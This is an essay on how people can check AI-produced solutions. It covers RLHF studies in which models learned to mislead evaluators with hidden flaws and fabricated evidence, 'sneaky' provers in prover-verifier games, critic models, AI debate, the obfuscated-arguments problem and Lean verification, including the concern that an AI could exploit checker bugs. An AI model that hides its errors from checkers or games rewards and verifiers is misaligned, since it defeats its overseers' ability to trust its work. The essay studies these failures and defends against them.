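The students in Selden and Selden's interviews judged attempts by other students who had sincerely tried to prove the theorem. Nobody had revised those attempts after learning which mistakes readers overlook. Even the researchers who planted errors in medical papers didn't keep rewriting the errors until reviewers missed them. Training an AI system on human approval is closer to that kind of rewriting, because developers adjust the system to write more like the attempts that won approval.

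### Choosing solutions by approval

Suppose a system writes 100 candidate solutions to a hard problem, and 10 of them are right. The checker accepts every right solution and catches 90% of the wrong ones, which is better than Selden and Selden's students did even after an hour of questions. She therefore accepts 19 solutions, the 10 right ones and nine of the 90 wrong ones, so 47% of the solutions she accepts are wrong.

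If half of the candidate solutions had been right, only 9% of those she accepted would have been wrong. The same checker is much less useful on hard problems because far more of the solutions she sees are wrong.

Letting the system try again makes this worse. Suppose it can't solve a problem, but there is a 10% chance that she will accept each wrong attempt. If the attempts are independent, there is a 65% chance that she will accept at least one of ten, and a 90% chance with 22. Sending doubtful work back, as Christiano suggested for programs that don't obviously halt, gives the system more chances to find a wrong solution that she accepts.

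### How training changes the mistakes

People miss some kinds of errors more often than others. Suppose that 80 of the 90 wrong solutions have an obvious flaw, which the checker always catches, and the other ten have a hidden flaw, which she catches one time in ten. She catches 81 of the 90, so her detection rate is 90%, as before.

Developers now train the system to write more solutions like those she accepted. Solutions with plain flaws disappear, because she never accepted any. The table shows two possible outcomes. In the middle column, the system produces correct solutions and solutions with hidden flaws in the ratio she accepted, ten to nine. In the last column, the problems are too hard for the system to solve more often, so it learns only to hide the flaws in its solutions.

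| Per 100 solutions | Before training | Learns to solve and to hide flaws | Learns only to hide flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 10 | 53 | 10 |
| Wrong, plain flaw | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, hidden flaw | 10 | 47 | 90 |
| Accepted | 19 | 95 | 91 |
| Share of accepted solutions that are wrong | 47% | about 45% | 89% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 10% | 10% |

When a system is trained on a checker's verdicts, it stops making the mistakes she can see. She then catches a smaller share of its mistakes, even though she is as good as ever at recognising each kind of flaw. This can happen without any intention to deceive her.

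In the middle column, training still helps a lot, because it makes the system right five times as often. But an accepted solution is hardly more likely to be right than before. A developer who looks only at approval can't tell the two outcomes apart, because approval rises from 19% to 95% in one and to 91% in the other.

These numbers are invented and extreme. A real system would probably keep making some plain mistakes, and a real checker might learn to spot hidden ones. To find out which column is closer to the truth, researchers need a measure of correctness that doesn't depend on the checker.

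### Did training teach models to mislead people?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), used two tasks with such a measure. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Several people, working without a time limit, had already determined the right answer. In the second, a model wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed every official test for its problem, and problems had 34 tests on average.

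Thirty-five evaluators from the freelancing site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, checked the answers to the questions. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten university students with Python experience checked the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which, and earned more for right verdicts.

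| Task and source of the training signal | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, human verdicts on similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences of chatbot users | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so the results look more like the last column of the invented example than the middle one. The detection rate for programs fell from about 70% to 52%. On the questions, the evaluators' error rate after training on similar verdicts was 58.5%, which is worse than chance.

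The people checking spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, against 540 for those written before it) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for actual correctness, wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the source of the reward seems to have mattered.

Training changed the mistakes in the model's programs. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training rewarded programs that passed the two simplest official tests. Afterward, the model's wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator thought of, whereas the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. In one example, the trained model's program fooled people even though it passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3%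 and didn't fool them.

The trained model's programs were also more tangled. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code stopped checking its logic and relied on tests, which the model had learned to pass. On the questions, the trained model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and more convincing made-up evidence, including statistics.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since disputed these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain a significant portion of the results. In their view, the bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, where a model earns the reward without doing the task. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

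This mainly weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models more misleading. The evaluators' verdicts still show how badly people can judge answers from a model that exploits gaps in their checking, however it came to do so. The LessWrong version of the critique also says it isn't questioning the general claim that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some separate support for that general claim. It reports that evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses after RLHF, which it describes as a 48% increase. Empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) also became substantially more common in a test set about marketplaces. But people can be satisfied with a vague answer without believing anything false, so this is weaker evidence than a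 measured fall in the detection rate. The incentive is well established in theory, but the size of its effect under normal training is still uncertain.

### Training solutions to be easy to check

Developers could instead reward a system for writing solutions that a checker can judge correctly. In the OpenAI study *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen, Leike and colleagues tried this on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers.

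They first trained a model only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate. A solution can therefore become harder to check even when nobody rewards the system for convincing people. This is compatible with what Wen and colleagues found when they trained for correctness, because such training doesn't reward a system for disguising its errors or for writing clearly.

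Kirchner and colleagues then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover had two roles:

- In the "helpful" role, it earned the most for a correct solution that convinced the verifier.
- In the "sneaky" role, it earned the most for an incorrect solution that convinced the verifier.

At the start of each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, each labelled correct or incorrect. In the invented example, this would be like showing the checker her mistakes so that she learns to catch more than one hidden flaw in ten. The prover then practised against the new verifier.

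As the rounds went on, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became more accurate. The contractors, who took no part in the training, also judged these solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to judge as those the model wrote before training, and they were correct considerably more often.

In a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed, the sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge, as expected if the sneaky prover was learning to hide its errors.

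They also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was correct. With small verifiers, accuracy eventually fell below 20%, the point at which they stopped each round. It generally took longer to fall that far with later verifiers, and with some of the larger ones it never did during the run. But the contractors weren't significantly better at judging solutions from later rounds, though this was also a potentially flawed pilot. So training against a stronger automatic checker doesn't necessarily make solutions easier for people to check.

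Making solutions easy to check lowered accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, 60% against 80% according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026). An overseer might accept the lower accuracy, because a system that is right less often can be more useful if she can tell when it is right.

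The loss of accuracy may also be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem in any way and training a second to turn the result into a readable justification. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* tests this approach and reports no loss of accuracy. The second model has to be faithful to the solver's reasoning, though. If it replaced bad reasoning with something more plausible, it would hide the flaws from whoever checks the solution.

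This is encouraging evidence about checking under time pressure, but less so about checking what people couldn't produce, because most adults can solve grade-school problems if they have more than 45 seconds. The method also needs known answers to determine which solutions the verifier should have rejected, and nobody has those answers for the problems where people most need help.

### When bad work stops looking bad

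Checkers have always relied partly on appearance. The novices who knew no calculus ranked students' answers fairly well because longer, tidier answers tended to be better. Tao describes a similar clue in professional mathematics in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*. He says a terrible mathematician would also write terribly and emphasise the wrong things, "but AI has broken that signal." He expects AI-written arguments to look convincing whether or not they are right.

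The loss is larger than it may seem, because appearance helps a checker before she starts checking. Suppose a journal receives 100 proofs, 10 right and 90 wrong, and that 81 of the wrong ones but only 1 of the right ones are badly written. A referee who sets aside the badly written proofs has 18 left to read, 9 right and 9 wrong. If she then accepts all the right ones and catches 90% of the wrong ones, only about 9% of the proofs she accepts will be wrong.

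Now suppose that all 100 are well written. She has more than five times as many proofs to read, and if she still catches 90% of the wrong ones, 47% of those she accepts will be wrong, as in the first example. Her ability to follow an argument is the same in both cases. (She does gain one right proof that she would have thrown away for its bad writing.)

### First Proof

An experiment in February 2026 tested how convincing wrong AI proofs can be. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research. They had solved each one with a proof of roughly five pages or less, but kept the proofs encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions with AI. They note that human experts had to judge the answers, because a correct proof could look quite different from theirs.

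Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reports that AI systems produced confident proofs for all ten problems in tests by First Proof's organizers, but only two were correct. Howlett describes the vast majority of outside submissions as apparently "very convincing nonsense" and reports that experts began to question several credible-looking solutions almost as soon as the organizers released their own solutions.

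OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems on 14 February. Six days later, it wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it had first thought its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but now believed it was incorrect. It changed its assessment because of the organizers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians.

This case shows that people with good reason to be careful, who had consulted experts, could still be wrong about a short proof. They also had help that the overseer of a new result wouldn't have, since the organizers already knew the answer. But this is only one proof, and OpenAI was judging its own work, so the case doesn't show that independent referees accepted a false proof.

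Human approval also partly shaped OpenAI's submission. For some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts, and after experts had commented, they asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some attempts. Asking for clarification can expose a gap, but it can also make the same mistake more persuasive.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an invalid proof for problem 7 that had a "highly concealed, fatal error". The proof also relied on an assumption that is false in general but that mathematicians accept in this context. An AI checker could easily object to the harmless assumption and miss the fatal error. Human checkers can make the same kind of mistake. In Selden and Selden's interviews, for example, JB focused on a bad equation that didn't matter.

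The organizers controlled the second round more tightly, running four AI systems themselves on ten new problems (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). They recruited about 30 specialists to referee the 39 solutions. Two or three referees reviewed each solution without knowing which system had written it. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution was correct or needed only minor revisions, so by June these systems were producing good proofs as well as convincing bad ones.

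The referees often found that solutions covered the routine parts in great detail but glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes by saying that a key claim followed from "standard arguments". It isn't clear that training for approval caused this, since people also become vague where they are stuck. One system's instructions may have encouraged it by telling ChatGPT 5.5 Pro not to return until it had a complete proof, which left little room for admitting failure.

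Whatever the cause, this pattern makes spot checks less useful. Suppose a referee closely examines five random steps of a 40-step proof. If a careless author has made mistakes in ten of the steps, she has a 78% chance of finding at least one. If the author has been careful elsewhere and made a mistake only at the one hard step, her chance falls to 12.5%. She would do better to go straight to the hard step, but knowing which step is hard takes some of the skill needed to write the proof.

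Citations also became a less reliable sign of care. The referees flagged references that were wrong, irrelevant or invented in at least 12 of the 39 solutions. One attempt at problem 3, which concerned the probability that a weighted sum of random events exceeds its average, depended on a lemma that it presented as a consequence of published work. The lemma was false and didn't seem to appear in the cited sources. All three referees recommended rejecting the solution, and somebody had to construct the counterexample included in their reviews.

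## Can machine help bring hard solutions within a weak checker's reach?

In First Proof's second round, someone had to construct a counterexample to show that the lemma behind one solution was false. Testing a counterexample usually takes less knowledge than finding one, so an AI system that found it would have saved the referees the harder part. With this kind of help, a person who can't judge a whole solution alone might still be able to check it, as long as she can do whatever checking remains.

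### Judging an objection

A critique is a claim that a solution has a particular flaw. A critic of Martin's false rule about coefficients, for example, could point out that under the rule a³ + a² + a should always be a multiple of 3, but it equals 14 when a is 2. Anyone who can work out 8 + 4 + 2 can confirm this. If the critic wrote only that the rule was unjustified, the reader would have to work out whether a justification exists, which many students had failed to do.

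People can also notice a flaw without understanding that it matters. Some of the students in Turkey noticed that an induction proof had no base case and still gave the wrong verdict. A critic who pointed out that the proof never checks n = 1 would have told them nothing new. They needed to see a false claim that induction seems to prove when the base case is left out.

In the OpenAI paper *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) report that people who saw a model's critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The critiques helped even with summaries that people had written to mislead, though Leike later conceded that those planted flaws weren't difficult to find. To confirm an objection, the evaluators mostly had to check the original text, which they could easily read. Saunders and colleagues also found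 signs that the models could recognise some bad answers without producing a critique that explained the fault. So if a critic raises no objection, that is weak evidence that a solution is sound.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to critique code, partly using bugs that contractors had inserted. The model caught more bugs than people paid to review the same code, and on naturally occurring errors, graders preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with the model found about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so their main contribution was to reject false reports.

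Recognizing false objections can save many sound programs from rejection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 programs have a serious bug, and a critic objects to 18 of these but also to 40 of the 80 sound ones. Someone who believes every objection rejects 58 programs, 40 of them sound. Someone who dismisses three quarters of the false objections, but also two real ones, rejects 26 programs, 10 of them sound. The contractors who sorted real objections from false ones were programmers. A person who can't program would have to run the code instead, which works only when the critic supplies an input that makes the program fail.

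How the machine presents its help matters too. In a more recent Google DeepMind experiment, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI assistant made people more accurate overall at checking facts in AI outputs. But they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. This fits the example of Martin's rule, since people do better with something they can test than with another opinion. Fact-checking is a fairly easy case, though, because comparing a date in a search result with the date in the answer takes no special training.

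### Models that check their own steps

Whether AI systems will make good critics depends on how well they can check hard work. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 80 recent mathematics competition problems and had three leading models of the time (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) solve them. Human experts then graded 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions, marking a step wrong if it contained a mistake, depended on an earlier one or lacked sufficient justification.

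Each of the three models also judged the steps of its own solutions. On nearly every problem, the model judged a larger share of the steps accurately than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues conclude that checking tends to be easier than generating, and that a checker may not need to be as powerful as the system it checks.

The comparison is biased towards checking, though, because a checker that catches no errors scores as well as the solver. If 60% of a model's steps are right and the model then calls every step right, it agrees with the experts on 60% of them. If it instead accepts 98% of the right steps and rejects only 14% of the wrong ones, it agrees with the experts on 64% of the steps. It then scores higher as a checker than as a solver, although it has missed most of the errors.

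Those two rates follow from the averages that Pandit and colleagues published for GPT-4.1, one of the 29 models they tested as checkers. The best checker, GPT-5, did far better, averaging 87% over right and wrong steps, but the weaker models accepted nearly everything. One mid-ranked model approved a proof by cases that had left out a case. The models' ranking as checkers also roughly matched their ability to solve hard problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking may require some solving ability.

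Checking was easier for the models, but that is weak evidence that it would be easier for people. A model that checks its own solution has the knowledge it used to write it, which an overseer who couldn't have written the solution lacks. The closest match to that overseer in this study is a weak model checking a stronger model's work, and the weak models did this badly. The comparison is imperfect, since it was people who noticed the missing case. The study treated the human experts' marks as correct, so it doesn't measure how often people make mistakes. The experts had official solutions to consult, and the marking took more than 500 hours including reviews, or about two and a half hours per solution.

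Asking many critics may not help much either. Pandit and colleagues found that a majority vote among up to 16 quick verdicts from one small model was hardly better than a single verdict. So a person who sees 16 copies of a critic agree learns little more than she would from one copy. Giving the model more time to think helped a lot.

### Two systems and a judge

A single critic can mislead the person by inventing a flaw. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, so that each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. They hoped lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

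Suppose that two systems, Anna and Ben, disagree about the total of 1,048,576 expenses. The judge can't add up so many numbers, but she can settle the dispute as follows:

1. Anna states the total.
2. The judge asks her for the totals of the first and second halves of the list, and confirms that they add up to the total she stated.
3. Ben says which half is wrong, and Anna splits that half in the same way.
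4. After 20 rounds only one expense is left, and the judge looks at the receipt.

If Anna's total is wrong, at least one of her two subtotals must be wrong too, so Ben always has a false claim to attack. If Anna honestly reports the right total, every subtotal is right too, and Ben loses when the judge sees the receipt. The judge reaches the right verdict on more than a million expenses by doing 20 additions and reading one receipt.

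Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect debaters, a judge who can check only NP claims by herself can decide any question in PSPACE, as the verifier in an interactive proof can. The theorem assumes that the judge makes no mistakes about the claims put to her, and that the debaters can always find the best next move, however much computing it takes. In their experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels.

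When a person judges an argument made in words, the steps are harder than adding two halves. The judge has to decide whether the smaller claims would establish the larger one, and this is where readers miss a case or confuse a claim with its converse. An opponent can help by pointing out that the argument doesn't cover n = 6, but the judge still has to see why that matters.

### When nobody can find the flaw

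Debaters, too, can fail to find the flaw in an argument, as Beth Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), after experiments at OpenAI in which people played the debaters. A dishonest debater could present a long argument without knowing where the flaw was. His opponent could be sure that the conclusion was false and still be unable to find the faulty step.

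For example, suppose Anna claims that the product of two 1000-digit primes has no factors except 1 and itself. She divides the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Ben knows that she is wrong, because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. But he can't factor the number, so he doesn't know which range to attack. Anna then divides the range he chooses in the same way, and the debate continues. If he has an even chance of guessing right each time, his range will still contain the smaller factor after ten rounds in only one of 1,024 debates. In the others, he ends up attacking a true claim and loses.

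In this case Ben could show the judge the test, but most questions have no such test. He could also tell her that there must be a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about an opponent's long, correct argument, so the judge can't let that objection win. Every part of the argument still looks fine to her, and neither debater can tell her more.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras replied in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover must then choose one estimate and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that smaller claim.

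If Anna splits the possible factors into 1,000 ranges, Ben no longer has to find the one that contains the smaller factor. He might instead give each range a 0.1% chance of containing it. Anna doesn't know where the factor is, so she can't show that any of his estimates is wrong. Together the estimates imply that her claim is false, so her argument no longer wins just because nobody can find its flaw.

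An honest prover may also be at a disadvantage. Suppose a correct argument has 1,000 independent steps and needs all of them. If the estimator gives each step a 99.99% probability of being right, the whole argument has about a 90% chance. At 99.9% per step, the chance falls to about 37%. The prover would have to win a dispute over less than a tenth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee an honest prover can win only if the argument meets certain stability conditions, which roughly mean that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. Nobody knows how many important true claims have arguments that meet these conditions. The result is a theorem, and people judging such a debate would still have to decide what the estimates imply.

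### Debates in front of people

Early trials with human judges were discouraging, as in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues. Longer exchanges went better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people debate questions about a story in front of judges who couldn't read it. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time.

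Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with AI systems in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw neither the story nor a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19, which many already had strong opinions about. Judges who watched two AI systems debate were 10% more accurate overall than those who heard from only one.

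These are good results, but the trials with stories don't test whether the judge needs the solver's skill. The judges weren't allowed to read the story, and could have answered many of the questions themselves if they had been. The debaters could quote from it, and the judges could see that the quotations were genuine. So the trials show that debate can pass evidence to someone who can understand it, but not whether it can help an overseer who has the whole proof and can't follow it.

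*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that weak AI judges did better with debate than when answering directly if only the debaters had seen the text. The results were mixed when judges and debaters had the same information, as in mathematics questions.

### What Lean checks

People don't have to check the steps of a formal proof themselves. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author writes the theorem as an exact statement and the proof as code. A large part of the software translates the code and its shortcuts into elementary steps. A small part, the kernel, then checks these steps against fixed rules of logic, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* explains.

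Argument C from Selden and Selden's interviews went from "3 divides n × n" to "3 divides n" without giving a reason. Lean would reject that step. To fix it, the author could cite Euclid's lemma, which is in Mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics. But the lemma applies only to primes, so he would also have to prove that 3 is prime. If he replaced 3 with 4, the step would be false, and Lean would reject it because he couldn't prove that 4 is prime.

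Writing a formal proof used to take enormous labour, as it did for Kepler's conjecture. AI systems have greatly reduced the work, and the largest example so far came on 20 November 2026.

### Seventeen million lines

On that day Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Some of these are the negative even numbers, and the hypothesis says that all the others are complex numbers with real part ½. If so, the prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be.

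According to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the timeline in Alpöge's announcement runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no proof written for people. At ten seconds a line, a person would need almost 24 years of full-time work just to read the code once.

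Alpöge couldn't have vouched for all of it. He had chosen the general approach, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. In a footnote quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he said that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his account of them "might make zero sense".

The newspaper expected the checks to take weeks. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct. The Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed the statement. It goes through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published on 12 November for anyone who hears that a proof has been "checked in Lean":

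1. Is the formal statement the right one? Alpöge used the statement of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people had compiled it without errors and obtained the same file of elementary steps.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Volunteers wrote a separate file with only the statement, and two independent programs confirmed that it matched what Alpöge had proved.
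4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a fault in Lean? Several checkers, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted the file of steps.

On the fourth answer, the sources disagree about whether Lean's official kernel had finished checking the exported file. The Lean and Mathlib communities list it among the programs that had. But a Russian news report, *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), says the check was still running on 22 November, according to a log kept by Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. This was a second pass, since the kernel also checks code as it compiles, and other checkers had already accepted all 175,187 modules.

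### The position since then

Alpöge had written that a human-readable version would exceed 250,000 pages. On 23 November he admitted that this was a joke and that he had made the code longer than necessary for fun. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages, which is no more readable in practice.

Two days later, Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, and the other has about 76,000. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking the 76,000-line version by computer on 26 November and found no errors. At ten seconds a line, a person could read that version in about five weeks, though reading it wouldn't mean following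 the argument. Rubinstein is also using AI systems to write an explanation for mathematicians. Its second version was 265 pages long and still had gaps.

At the start of December, the Clay Mathematics Institute hadn't decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was "super excited" but noted that no human yet fully understood the proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he had told The New York Times he was 98 or 99% certain it was correct. Maynard could give that figure within days, while the referees of the Kepler proof gave almost the same one after several years of reading. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks behind Maynard's figure.

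This is probably the clearest case yet of people confirming a solution that none of them could have produced or even read. A machine checked the reasoning, so they only had to check a one-line statement.

### The line that people have to read

Checking that line still takes knowledge. It mentions the zeta function, so somebody has to make sure that Mathlib's zeta function is Riemann's. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they formalised the theory of this function and stated the hypothesis. They did both well before Alpöge's announcement, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have worded the statement to suit the proof. They also used the theory to prove a famous older theorem about primes, which they might not have managed with a faulty definition.

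Checking is much faster for someone with the right knowledge. The link blog skybrian quotes a mathematician who received a 12-page, AI-written argument about Hopf algebras, a kind of algebraic structure. He refused to read it and asked for a Lean version, which arrived four hours later. He glanced through the 1,076 lines to make sure the code wouldn't delete his files. Then he checked that the theorem used only concepts from Mathlib, that its conclusion was that a counterexample exists, and that the proof compiled, all in less than five minutes. He needed to know what a Hopf algebra is and which question he wanted answered, but not how to find the counterexample.

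Someone without that knowledge could still accept a proof of the wrong statement. Lean would accept argument D, with small repairs, as a proof of the converse, and the checker would have to notice that the formal statement was reversed. Most of the future teachers of years 5 to 8 in the Turkish study missed this fault in an ordinary argument, and they would probably miss it in the formal statement for the same reason, though they would have only one line to examine.

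Formal definitions can also differ from what a reader expects. In Lean, subtracting one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from another has to give a natural number, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. This makes n − (n + 1) = 0 a theorem for every natural number n. The proof is correct, but a reader who doesn't know the convention will misunderstand what it proves.

The problem is worse if the author wants to deceive. In a December 2025 discussion among Lean users, Rute and Hernández (2025) considered whether people can always find some way to trick Lean. Hernández distinguished proofs that abuse the compiler from those where the theorem "isn't even the correct one". Programs such as SafeVerify look for the first kind of trick. An author can also slip in an extra assumption, from which almost anything might follow, though some tools list every assumption a proof uses. But no program can check whether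 the statement is the one the reader cares about unless somebody has already written down the right statement, as Loeffler and Stoll had.

### Does formalisation only move the trust?

Sceptics can object that a person who relies on Lean hasn't checked the proof. She has exchanged trust in the author for trust in software, and software has bugs. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, agrees in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that this became a practical concern in 2026. He recalls a spike of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers after AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug because that was easier than proving the theorem. Breitner hasn't seen an AI system try this without being asked to.

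One defence is to use several checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. There were 36 checkers by December, according to Breitner. But a mistake in Lean's logic could affect them all. Breitner therefore wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. It was one of the programs that checked Alpöge's proof.

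This doesn't remove the need for trust. The guarantee for con-leche assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. People also have to trust the computer and whatever checked the proof about con-leche. The objection is therefore correct, but what people have to trust is now a few small things that stay the same from one proof to the next. Experts can examine a kernel for years and everyone can benefit, whereas a referee has to start again with each new paper. Any remaining bug would affect many proofs at once, which is a good reason to keep looking for bugs.

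It is harder to know whether to trust the statement being proved, because outside well-known problems each task needs a new one. Suppose a customer asks an AI system for a program that sorts lists, with a formal proof that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this statement, because the customer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. To catch the mistake, she has to notice an omission, a kind of error people often miss in spreadsheets. For a program the size of an operating system, a complete statement could be long enough to need its own checkers.

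Many questions have no exact statement. Lean could verify the statistics in a medical paper but not whether the doctors assigned patients to treatments at random, and faulty randomization was one of the errors that Schroter and colleagues planted. Lean could also confirm that a plan meets some definition of safety, but people would then have to argue about the definition. Carlsmith's hardest category, conceptual research, consists mostly of such arguments.
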